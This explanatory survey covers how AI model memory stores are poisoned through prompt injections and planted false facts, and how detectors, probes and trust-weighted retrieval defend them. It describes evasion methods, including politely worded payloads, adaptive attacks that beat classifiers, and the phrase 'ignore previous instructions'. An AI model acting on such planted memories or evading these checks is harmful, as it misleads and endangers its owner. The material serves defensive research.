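### Would a detector have caught the messages?

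Torres and colleagues tested two content detectors on both versions of their payloads. One, DataFilter, is a version of Llama trained to detect prompt injections. The other, PromptArmor, is ChatGPT (here GPT-5.4-mini) prompted to look for them.

| Detector | Directive payloads caught | Descriptive payloads caught |
|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted ChatGPT judge | 85% | 6% |

The two versions of a scenario had the same goal, so the fall from 85% to 6% is hard to explain except by wording. Torres and colleagues noticed that the judge tended to call messages with authoritative language prompt injections. They conclude that the judge reacts to tone and that polite language easily fools it.

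The test included only 16 descriptive payloads, so 6% is about one payload. The researchers also ran the detectors only on hostile messages, so the test doesn't measure the false-positive rate. A judge that reacts to tone would presumably also flag a genuine email from a bossy client.

The 6% may also have a simpler explanation. The judge had to decide whether a message contained a prompt injection, and a courteous notice about a new address arguably doesn't. In that case, making the judge less sensitive to tone wouldn't help much. The judge would need a different question, such as what could happen if the message were false, and some information about who sent it. AM-Sentry, the defence Torres and colleagues propose, provides both.

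### How AM-Sentry scores a memory

AM-Sentry checks a memory before saving it and again when a search retrieves it. The first check has three settings. The loosest uses a language model to check only whether the information is likely to be useful later.

In the middle setting, the model gives the memory four scores from 0 to 1. These are *o* for its origin, *r* for its reliability, *t* for its type and *u* for its usefulness. Ordinary code then calculates an overall usefulness *U* and a vulnerability *V*:

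*U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

*V* = *t* × (1 − *o*)

The code saves the memory only if *U* is above 0.4 and *V* is below 0.6.

Under the scoring guidance, an email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2, and an instruction has a type score of 1. A stranger's command therefore has a vulnerability of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the code rejects it. But contact information has a type score of 0.1, so the accountant message has a vulnerability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model rates the address as essential (*u* = 1), its usefulness is at least 0.6 even with a reliability of zero, and the code would save it.

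The formula treats instructions as the main danger, so descriptive wording evades it. Consistent with this, Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry's middle setting still saved at least 70% of descriptive payloads with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini.

The strictest setting uses a seven-item checklist. The most important item is whether the memory could change the assistant's behaviour, for instance by redirecting messages, and a bad enough score on this item leads to immediate rejection. The other items are:

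- whether it affects sensitive data
- how trusted its source is
- whether it contradicts other memories
- whether it gives directions
- whether anyone could verify it
- whether it has a clear future use

Code combines these six scores and rejects the memory if the total is too low. A second model then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first model. It receives the scores and the source information but not the text, so the text can't manipulate it directly.

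When a search later retrieves memories, another check can filter them before they reach the assistant. A model drops any that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, contain directions from an untrusted source, or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted outside source.

### What the strictest setting achieved

| Measure, for descriptive payloads | GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini | Llama 3.1 8B |
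|---|---|---|
| Saved, with the strictest saving check | 15% | 77% |
| Took effect, with the retrieval check added | Under 12% | 20% |

By comparison, A-MAC, an existing filter that checks only for usefulness, saved 84% of the payloads on average. The combined result is still a large improvement, although the two rows of the table measure different things, since a saved payload doesn't always take effect even without a retrieval check.

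Llama did not reliably follow the checklist's precise format, though the retrieval check made up for much of this. AM-Sentry's results depend on the model that does the scoring, so Llama's weak result matters to an owner who runs a small model at home to keep notes private.

The defence seems to do little harm to the assistant's answers in ordinary use. For the A-Mem design, the score for how closely answers matched reference answers fell by at most 0.04 with most models. ExpeL generally did worse as the settings became stricter. The simulated week included genuine changes, such as extended deadlines, so the test penalised a filter for discarding updates.

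These averages don't show how AM-Sentry would treat a real message giving an accountant's new address. A checklist strict enough to reject the fake message would probably reject the real one too. That may be acceptable if the software notifies the owner of what it has rejected. Otherwise the assistant will keep sending invoices to an address the accountant no longer uses.

Torres and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the weights in their formulas by intuition. They tested only emails and calendar invitations in a simulated week, not the documents and web pages an owner might clip. Most importantly, none of their attackers knew about AM-Sentry. An attacker who has read the published checklist could write a message to score well on it. *MemSentry* (2026), a proposal from September, adds fixed rules about authority and security that apply whatever a message's risk score.

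## What content detectors catch and how often they are wrong

Suppose the owner runs a content detector over all 5,000 notes and it flags 80 of them. How many of those 80 are malicious depends on the detector's recall (the share of malicious notes it flags), its false-positive rate (the share of harmless notes it flags), and the number of malicious notes in the store, which nobody knows. That number varies between stores, so a detector that works well in one can be nearly useless in another.

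### Rules that match phrases

The simplest detector is a list of phrases. The software flags any note that contains "ignore previous instructions" or something close to it. Such rules are fast enough for enormous collections. Khodayari and colleagues used them to search the web because a trained detector would have cost too much to run on more than a billion pages.

Phrase rules produce many false alarms. In the public web archive Common Crawl, Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them, or 43%, as real injections. The rest included tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection. Google ran a similar search and found that most of the initial matches were harmless, often because they came from research papers and security blogs. Sewani explains in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that security writers describe attacks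 using the same phrases that attackers use to carry them out. An owner who clips articles about AI security would see many of these false alarms.

A malicious note that contains none of the listed phrases, such as the accountant message, simply passes.

### Trained classifiers and the NotInject test

A trained classifier is a small language model that estimates the probability that a text is an attack. Instead of writing rules, its developers give it thousands of labelled examples, and training adjusts the model until it separates attacks from harmless texts. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) used about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections to train its classifier.

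Unlike a phrase rule, a classifier can recognise an attack whose wording no one has listed. But it learns whatever separates its training examples, which may be a shortcut such as the word "ignore", which is more common in injections than elsewhere. Li and Liu gave a popular classifier from ProtectAI a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. The classifier labelled the question an injection and put nearly all of its internal weighting on that one word.

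To measure this kind of over-flagging, they built a test set called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts, and calculated the difference for each word *w*:

Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*_harmless(*w*) − *R*_attack(*w*)

The most frequent word has rank 1, so a large difference in rank marks a word that is much more typical of attacks. A language model and three human reviewers removed words that had nothing to do with attacks. The language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two or three of the remaining words, and people checked them. Since all the sentences are harmless, every flag is a false alarm.

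In 2024, four open-source classifiers each flagged more than 40% of the harmless sentences in the NotInject dataset as attacks. Random guessing would have flagged 50%. Two other detectors did well on NotInject but missed too many real attacks.

Li and Liu also found a partial remedy. They ran the classifier on each word fragment in its vocabulary separately. A lone fragment can't be an attack, so any fragment the classifier flagged was a shortcut it had learned. They generated harmless sentences containing those fragments, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier. Average accuracy across attacks, ordinary text and NotInject rose above 83%.

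Newer models do better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several current safety filters on NotInject. Granite did worst, flagging 1.77% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%. Two filters flagged nothing, but that alone is weak evidence that they work well, because a filter that never flags anything also gets a perfect score on NotInject.

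### A second language model as judge

Another approach is to use a general-purpose language model to check whether the text contains an injection. The model can use the surrounding text, so it can often distinguish an instruction aimed at an assistant from the same words quoted in a tutorial. Google used Gemini this way to sort the phrase matches by whether the suspicious text belonged to the page or looked out of place, and people then reviewed the results.

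The judge in the GhostWriter study caught only 6% of politely worded payloads, possibly because a judge that checks for injected instructions is likely to pass a note that contains none.

A large test on real documents found the same weakness. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Some applicants had hidden text in their files to impress screening software, usually in white or tiny letters. More than 90% of the affected résumés contained no instruction, only things like extra skills or invented experience. The researchers ran three general detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of them with hidden text of this kind:

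| Detector | Malicious résumés flagged, out of 100 | Share of flags that were right | Time per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a trained classifier | 5 | 45.5% | 0.03 seconds |
| PromptArmor, a language model as judge | 7 | 58.3% | 0.79 seconds |
| DataSentinel, a bait test | 87 | 0.9% | 1.14 seconds |

Unlike the other two, DataSentinel gives a language model a trivial task, such as repeating a secret word while ignoring the text under test. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has presumably diverted it, and DataSentinel flags the text. In principle, this detects an attack by its effect rather than its wording. But DataSentinel flagged nearly all the résumés, harmless or not, so its 87 hits are little evidence that it can recognize an attack. It would also be likely to miss a plain statement about an accountant's address, which probably wouldn't stop a model from repeating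 a word.

PromptGuard raised about six false alarms on 9,900 harmless résumés, a rate of 0.06%. Two years earlier, a classifier of the same name had flagged more than 40% of the harmless texts in NotInject. The comparison is rough because Meta has released more than one version, but the false alarm rate clearly depends a great deal on the type of harmless text.

### Probes that read the assistant's activations

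Unlike the detectors described so far, which examine the text from outside the assistant's model, a probe is a small classifier that uses data from inside the model as it processes the text. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states. The probe takes one of these lists as its input.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) is the most thorough test of this idea for assistants. It covers eight models whose internals are open to inspection, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each model worked through AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, in which some tool results contained attacks. Just before each of the model's turns, the researchers recorded the hidden state *h* at a given layer. They labelled it positive if the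 latest tool result contained an attack, whether or not the model then obeyed it.

The probe itself is about as simple as a classifier can be:

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Training finds the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and a standard function turns *z* into a probability. If such a simple formula works, the hidden state must already contain the information in an easily readable form.

Dong and colleagues used 92 test settings, each combining a set of standing instructions, a simulated environment and a style of attack. They trained the probes on eight settings. For the hardest test they used 16 others, in which the instructions, the environment and the attack were all new to the probes. They report AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with an attack than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probes on the best layer reached between 0.934 and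 0.979, depending on the model.

The probes also transferred well. One trained on the model Qwen3-8B scored 0.965 on two other collections of attacks without retraining. A probe trained in English scored 0.940 on a Chinese version of the tasks, and one trained in Chinese scored 0.953 on the English version. The Qwen3-8B probe also worked on transcripts from other models. An owner who can't read the activations of their assistant because it runs on a company's closed model could therefore run the transcript through a small open model and probe that model's activations.

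These figures call for some caution. With little training data, the probes did much better on familiar settings than on new ones, which suggests they had learned shortcuts, as the early classifiers had. More data narrowed the gap. The researchers also selected the best layer by its score on the hardest test, which slightly inflates the results. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, but an owner has to choose a cut-off, and the false-positive rate depends on that choice.

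The probe responds to different things in different models. Dong and colleagues compared its scores with how strongly each model favoured various prepared statements. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was a statement that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond. The attacks in these tests tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for, so the results don't show how a probe would score the accountant message, which contains no directive and helps with what the user requested.

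The models often obeyed an attack even when their activations showed its presence, so Dong and colleagues had the software insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe's score passed 0.5. On the hardest attacks, the success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for the larger Qwen3.5-27B. A probe that only triggers a warning can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm. In tasks without attacks, the smaller model completed slightly more tasks than before and the larger one slightly fewer.

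### How common malicious text is

To work out how likely a flagged note is to be malicious, the owner needs the base rate, the share of all notes that are malicious. No one has measured this for private notes, so the owner has to estimate it from other kinds of text.

The résumé study is the best source on documents that strangers send to a decision-maker. Zhang and colleagues built a detector for hidden text and ran it on 196,682 résumés. It flagged 2,030, or about 1%. The true rate could be lower or higher, although they call this figure a conservative lower bound. In a manual check, about 86% of the flags were right, which would lower the figure to 0.9%. To look for missed cases, they read 100 of the 61,151 résumés that two separate detectors had passed, and found none. However, up to about 3% of the passed résumés could still contain hidden text, which would mean more missed cases than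 detected ones.

Applicants also have an unusually strong reason to cheat. Most of the hidden text was there to match keywords, and only about 140 résumés, or 1 in 1,400, contained hidden instructions.

Malicious text is much rarer on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues took 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million. If the owner had clipped 5,000 pages at random, the expected number with an injection would be 0.04.

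Two reports from April 2026 describe prompt injections found on the web, though neither gives a rate. Google found pranks, requests to AI summarisers, attempts at search promotion and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, describes ten cases from live websites. One contained complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and another asked AI systems to credit the site's author and keep inserting the word "cows". He takes the reuse of the same wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

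All three web searches began with known phrases, and Google acknowledges that its method might miss uncommon wording. None covered private email, which is how the accountant message arrived. The web figures are therefore a minimum, and the true numbers may be much higher.

At the résumé rate of 1%, 50 of the 5,000 notes would be malicious. A rate of 0.1%, or 5 notes, is closer to the figure for résumés with hidden instructions. Even 5 may be an overestimate for someone who writes most of their own notes.

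### The calculation for 5,000 notes

For the detector, we can use the rates that Karunanidhi (2026) measured in *Utility Under Attack* for a system that screens an assistant's memories. That system caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless sentences.

Suppose 50 of the 5,000 notes are malicious. The detector flags 0.832 × 50 ≈ 42 of them and misses 8. It also flags 0.015 × 4,950 ≈ 74 of the harmless notes. The owner therefore has 116 flagged notes to read, and 36% of them are malicious.

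Now suppose only 5 of the 5,000 notes are malicious. The detector flags 0.832 × 5 ≈ 4 of them, but the number of false alarms hardly changes, at 0.015 × 4,995 ≈ 75. Only about 1 in 19 flagged notes is malicious.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flagged notes that are malicious is:

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When malicious notes are rare, most flags are false alarms because the detector checks so many harmless notes. With this detector, about 89 of the 5,000 notes would have to be malicious for half of the flags to be correct.

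A recall of 0.832 applies to attacks that look like attacks. For politely worded ones, the 6% from the GhostWriter study may be more realistic. That study didn't measure false positives, so the table keeps the rate at 1.5%:

| Malicious notes | Recall | Malicious notes flagged | Malicious notes missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83.2% | 42 | 8 | 74 | 36% |
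| 5 | 83.2% | 4 | 1 | 75 | 5% |
| 50 | 6% | 3 | 47 | 74 | 4% |
| 5 | 6% | 0.3 | 4.7 | 75 | 0.4% |

If 50 notes are malicious and the detector catches 6% of them, the owner reads 77 flagged notes to find 3 malicious ones. The scan barely lowers the share of malicious notes, from 1% of all notes to 0.95% of those that pass.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides this problem. If 5 notes are malicious, the detector with 83.2% recall has an accuracy of 98.5%, which is lower than the 99.9% of a program that passes every note. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes the same difficulty with data from a public competition to attack an email assistant, where fewer than 1% of submissions fully succeeded. An owner comparing products therefore needs to know the recall, the false-positive rate, and the kind of text the developer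 used to measure each.

### Why the 1.5% may be too high

The false-positive rate of 1.5% comes from NotInject, whose sentences all contain words chosen to set off detectors. Ordinary notes about invoices and holidays would probably cause fewer false alarms. The figure is also imprecise because it represents only 5 of 339 sentences. That result is compatible with a rate from about 0.5% to 3.4% by the usual statistical methods, or between 24 and 170 false alarms in the owner's store.

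In a test on more ordinary text, Karunanidhi loaded 124,462 harmless rounds of conversation into the same system, which wrongly refused 109 of them, or 0.088%. At that rate, the 5,000 notes would produce about 4 false alarms. With 5 malicious notes in the store, about half of the flags would be right.

But 0.088% is probably too low for clipped notes. All 109 refusals were for text that looked like a leaked password, and the count leaves out anything the system flagged but still saved. The system also treats conversation as fairly trusted, so its language-model check, which runs mainly on outside text such as a stranger's email, probably examined very little of it. The owner's true rate may lie between the two figures, and closer to 1.5% if the owner collects articles about computer security.

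A detector can also look much better than it is when it is tested on unsuitable harmless examples. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects an earlier result of this kind for a detector that monitors the assistant's behaviour instead of the text. Its developers first measured false positives on sessions where a defence had stopped an attack. They then tested it on ordinary sessions in which 13 models looked something up in memory and drafted or sent a status email. It flagged 24.7% of these sessions when the lookup was optional and 57.6% when it was required. The detector was flagging every session in which the assistant read its memory before sending something, which is how an assistant normally handles email.

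The owner can measure a detector's false-alarm rate by running it on a few hundred notes that they wrote themselves. Those notes are harmless, so each flag is a false alarm. The owner would learn little about the rate on clipped material, which differs in style, but could rule out a detector that flags too many of their own notes to be usable.

### Attackers who adapt

The recall figures so far come from fixed collections of attacks, written without the particular detector in mind. A real attacker can revise an attack that fails and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who did this with plenty of computing power. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attackers achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

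Four of the 12 were stand-alone detectors. The attackers got past three of them (ProtectAI's classifier, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) in more than 90% of cases, and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. They also defeated DataSentinel, the bait test. A public competition with more than 500 participants produced 123 successful injections even under the strictest detector setting. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

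Nasr and colleagues explain that many of the successful attack texts weren't obviously harmful. One looked like a routine office policy about keeping records. A detector strict enough to catch it would also raise false alarms on many genuine office policies.

These results show what a persistent attacker can eventually achieve when they see the detector's score after each attempt, not how likely a single email is to get through. A stranger who emails a thousand self-employed people gets no such feedback and doesn't know which detector, if any, each person uses. But several of these classifiers are free to download, so an attacker could practise on a private copy before sending anything.

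It is unclear whether probes hold up better. Dong and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on two models, and the probes still scored at least 0.956, but neither attack was much of a test against someone trying to evade the probe. In one, the attacker revised the text until it fooled the assistant, without trying to fool the probe. The other only added a sentence asking the model not to represent the attack internally. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that other researchers have evaded an earlier kind of activation-based detector, and that another team bypassed all eight indirect-injection defences it examined.

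### The case for a cheap first layer

No detector that works from the text alone can be right about every message. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried but still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Such attacks seem to be common. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed on the web. Their phrase search favoured repetitive attacks, but a short list of rules would stop the repetitive attacks they found.

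Detection can be fast and inexpensive if simple checks run first. The résumé detector that Zhang and colleagues used for their main count starts on the user's own machine with rules about appearance, such as flagging letters smaller than 4 points or text almost the same colour as the page. Only about 2% of the résumés needed a language model, which received just the suspicious excerpts and classified them as deliberate or not. On average, each file cost $0.0001 and took 1.35 seconds, so 5,000 files of similar length would cost about 50 cents and take less than two hours.

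The researchers' other detector used a model to find differences between an image of every page and all the extracted text. 93% of its flags were correct, compared with 86% for the first detector, but checking 5,000 files would cost about $67 and take 34 hours.

The owner learns more by running both detectors and comparing the results than by running either alone. Of the 62,029 résumés that both detectors processed, both flagged 517. Researchers checked 100 of those by hand, and all were malicious. When only the cheaper detector flagged a résumé, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 48% when only the expensive one did. Acting only on joint flags would avoid nearly all false alarms but miss about 200 of the roughly 720 malicious résumés that at least one detector found.

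If the software deletes flagged notes, a false-positive rate of 1.5% destroys about 75 harmless notes in the first scan, perhaps including the one with the accountant's real address. If it sets them aside for review, the owner spends an hour or two reading them at the start. After that, someone who saves ten notes a day would see about one false alarm a week.

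## False statements that contain no instruction

Suppose the stranger's message about the accountant is shortened, so that the owner's note contains only the words "My accountant's email address" followed by the stranger's address. The note contains no request, no hidden text and no tone to judge. The only thing wrong with it is that it is false. Planting false statements for an assistant to rely on later is false-fact poisoning, a form of memory poisoning that needs no instruction.

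Karunanidhi devoted most of *Utility Under Attack* to this kind of attack. In one example, a user has 20 Spotify playlists. The planted memory is a short exchange in which the user asks how many playlists they have and the assistant answers 15.

### Why the words can't show that a statement is false

"You have 15 playlists" is true of some people and false of others, so a detector can't judge it from the sentence alone. Karunanidhi adds that a program could spot the wrong number only if it already had the right one, in which case the assistant wouldn't need the memory. Unlike the earlier argument against exact detection, which was about who had the authority to make a request, this one is about facts, so it applies even to an assistant that never follows instructions from its notes.

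A reader can spot a few false statements from the text alone, such as an invitation for 31 February. A language model would also reject "Paris is the capital of Italy", but only by using knowledge from its training. It learned nothing in training about the owner's accountant. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate category for statements that a model's training doesn't cover. A statement φ is neither true nor false for a model when *P*(φ | *K*) and *P*(not φ | *K*) both fall below a threshold, where *K* is what the model learned in training.

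Probes that read a model's activations can detect planted instructions, but they would probably detect few false statements that contain no instruction. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether a statement is true.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, found that language models write true and false sentences in the same style, although people tend to write differently when they lie. Their detector was good at spotting a machine-written sentence in a news article, but it was right 71% of the time when it had to separate false machine-written answers from true ones. Its accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing, when the researchers reversed the meaning of statements by adding or removing "not" in two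 places per article.

More training doesn't seem to help much either. Dash and colleagues retrained or adapted four prompt-injection defences using examples of memory poisoning, but the defences did not become meaningfully more accurate. The researchers think this is because the attack text looks like legitimate content.

### A memory test with 360 false notes

Karunanidhi measured the damage with LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions, each answered somewhere in a chat history of about 50 conversations. The test used Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi built. Aegis saved each exchange as a separate memory, retrieved the 15 that best matched the question, and passed them to Claude Sonnet 5. The model had to answer from those memories alone or say that they didn't contain the answer. On a random sample of 120 questions, its accuracy was 0.850.

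For each of these questions, another model then invented a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that asserted it, reusing the question's main words. It did this in a single pass, without revising the wording. The 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the corpus, and accuracy fell to 0.300.

Every search returned all three false memories among its 15 results (20%) and ranked one of them first.

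Karunanidhi reports the result as utility retained, which is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without an attack. Here it is 0.300 / 0.850, or 35%. The more common attack success rate would miss an attack that left the assistant unable to answer anything, and it doesn't measure how much a defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Measuring lost quality is a slightly older idea. *ER-MIA* (2026), for example, reported that planted instructions lowered one memory system's average score on another benchmark by up to 27.1%. Utility retained doesn't account for the severity of errors, so a wrong number of playlists counts as much as an invoice sent to a stranger.

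The attack was also more concentrated than the 1.2% figure suggests. Karunanidhi aimed three false memories at every test question, so the experiment didn't measure the effect on questions the attacker hadn't targeted. In the owner's store, one false note about the accountant would affect requests about the accountant and probably little else. The experiment shows how easily a false note determines the answers on its topic, but it doesn't show that 1.2% of false text would ruin two-thirds of an ordinary store.

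### Ten detectors on five collections

Aegis screens every memory before saving it. It checks the format, looks for passwords and personal data, applies rules for typical injections, and can then consult a language model. This pipeline refused none of the 360 false memories. With a sample of this size, the true refusal rate for such text could be as high as about 1%.

To show that the pipeline was not bad overall, Karunanidhi compared ten configurations on five collections of text. One collection contained 263 direct injections and another contained 250 indirect ones. The other three were harmless: the 339 NotInject sentences full of trigger words, 750 ordinary texts from the Dolly collection, and 750 artificial memory entries.

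| System | Direct attacks caught | Indirect attacks caught | NotInject flagged | Dolly flagged | Artificial memories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple phrase rules | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM Guard | 41.4% | 65.6% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
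| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Aegis without a language model | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aegis with GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |

Karunanidhi's summary reports a recall of 83.2% alongside a false-positive rate of 1.5%, but no single configuration achieved both. Without a language model, Aegis had a false-positive rate of 1.5% and caught 62% of the indirect attacks. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the false-positive rate to 3.5%, which would mean about 175 false alarms in 5,000 harmless notes instead of 75.

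Claude Haiku 4.5 also did better alone than as the last stage of Aegis, with no more false alarms. The earlier stages are useful for their speed, taking tens of microseconds per text while the trained classifiers take about 200 milliseconds. The earlier stages caught 62% of indirect attacks, but the injection rules caught none of these. All the detections came from the check for passwords and personal data, which reacted to password-like strings in the attacks.

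The full pipeline detected injections competently but caught no false statements. Karunanidhi did not run the other products on the 360 memories, so the conclusion that they would also fail comes from the argument about missing knowledge, not from a measurement.

### Implausible and contradictory notes

A detector that flags unlikely statements can miss false ones that are plausible, and the attacker can choose a plausible one, since 15 playlists is as believable as 20. Small departures from the truth may even be more dangerous than large ones. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark that gave five models corrupted reference texts, found that moderate contradictions can do more damage than obvious ones. It also found that a model's accuracy without any reference text didn't reliably predict how well it handled corrupted text, so a model that knows more is not necessarily safer.

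The owner's other notes may offer better evidence of whether a statement is false. But a conflict with an older note doesn't show which note is wrong, and a false note won't conflict with any older note if it is the first on its subject.

The model can't reliably resolve a conflict between true evidence and false memories by itself. In a later run with the same false memories, Karunanidhi found that the search also returned the true evidence for 99% of the questions, yet accuracy was still only 0.3167. With the true evidence and three false memories in its context, the model usually gave the false answer or abstained.

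A fixed rule could decide instead. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, simulated four rules with 400 trials for each combination. In every trial, four trusted statements supported the true value and an attacker added between 1 and 50 false ones. The figures are attack success rates:

| Rule for settling the conflict | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
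| The newest statement wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The majority wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Confident wording earns more trust | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The channel limits trust | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A rule that treats confident wording as a sign of reliability fails because the attacker chooses the wording. Singh's software gave planted statements with words such as "Confirmed" and "verified" an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hesitant ones.

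The successful rule sets reliability *r* to the lower of two scores, one for the wording and one for the channel. It then updates the probability of each value. With two candidate values, a statement multiplies the odds of the value it supports by

*r* / (1 − *r*)

The simulated attacker's channel had a score of 0.2, so each false statement multiplied the odds of the false value by at most 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and repetition made that value less credible. At a score of 0.5, a statement has no effect. Above that, enough repetition will make the false value more likely than the true one. Singh found the protection reliable up to a score of 0.5 and absent above about 0.55.

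The formula also discounts true statements that come through a low-scoring channel. When Singh sent genuine corrections through a channel with a score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% where there was a lot of conflicting evidence. The accountant's real announcement would arrive through such a channel. Singh also assumed that every channel was scored correctly.

Sharma tried to outvote false notes by random sampling. The software retrieves 20 notes, samples 5 at random, and generates an answer from them. It does this for five samples and takes the majority answer. If one note is false, each sample has a 75% chance (15/20) of leaving it out. Even if the false note determines the answer whenever it is sampled, it appears in three or more of the five samples only 10.4% of the time. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time.

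This depends on there being few false notes. With three false notes among 15, as in Karunanidhi's test, the same calculation gives 88%, which is not a guarantee. Sharma's method also uses a judge to sort the answers into correct, malicious and neither, which is hard to do without some knowledge of the right answer.

### Checking a second source

The owner could check the claim against outside sources, which works because it brings in outside knowledge, but this costs more than the attack. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, had language models write false or misleading news articles and had an AI agent check them by searching the web. An article cost 1.45 US cents on average to write and 17.86 cents to check. At that price, checking 5,000 notes would cost nearly $900, although a short note should be cheaper to check than an article.

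Huang and colleagues point out that a web search can't verify claims that depend on private data. A search might find the accountant's address on a public website, but not the number of the owner's playlists. For many private facts, the only other source is the owner or someone the owner can phone, so it makes sense to check with them only before actions that would be hard to undo.

The outside information can be metadata (information about the notes, as opposed to their text) instead of a fact-check. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, look for signs of coordinated attacks in metadata. A single email to the owner might leave no such signs, but a provenance label would still record that the content arrived by email.

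### When a trusted note outranks a false one

Aegis gives each memory a trust level according to its channel. In Karunanidhi's experiment, the genuine conversations were "internal" and the false memories "untrusted". Leaving aside smaller terms, such as one for age, the search ranks a memory *m* for a query *q* by a weighted sum:

score(*m*) = *w*ₛ · sim(*q*, *m*) + *w*ₜ · *τ*(*m*)

Here *w*ₛ is the weight for similarity and *w*ₜ the weight for trust. The trust value *τ* is 0.7 for internal memories and 0 for untrusted ones.

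Suppose a trusted memory has similarity *a* and an untrusted one has similarity *u*. The trusted one ranks higher when

*w*ₛ*a* + 0.7*w*ₜ > *w*ₛ*u*

Subtracting *w*ₛ*a* from both sides and dividing by *w*ₛ gives

*u* − *a* < 0.7*w*ₜ / *w*ₛ

The right-hand side is the margin, meaning the largest advantage in similarity that the trust term can overcome. (One sentence in the paper states this condition backwards, but the paper's graph agrees with the version here.)

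By default, Aegis used *w*ₛ = 0.60 and *w*ₜ = 0.15, so the margin was 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories scored 0.32 higher in similarity than the genuine evidence because their wording resembled the questions. That exceeded the margin, so they still ranked higher. Karunanidhi then tried *w*ₛ = 0.45 and *w*ₜ = 0.35, which raised the margin to 0.544.

| Configuration | Margin | Accuracy | Utility retained | False share of retrieved text | False memory ranked first |
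|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.850 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no weight for trust | 0 | 0.300 | 35% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, default weights | 0.175 | 0.317 | 37% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, larger weight for trust | 0.544 | 0.475 | 56% | 8.8% | 2% |

The default weights added only two correct answers out of 120 questions, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.80). Karunanidhi admits choosing them by intuition. The larger weight produced a real improvement but recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

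### Why the larger weight works by exclusion

With the larger weight, an untrusted memory loses 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245 points, while similarity adds at most 0.45. To outrank a trusted memory, it needs a similarity at least 0.544 higher. This is impossible if the trusted memory has a similarity of 0.46 or more, because similarity cannot exceed 1. Each question had about 250 memories on related topics, so there were usually enough moderately similar trusted ones to fill all 15 places.

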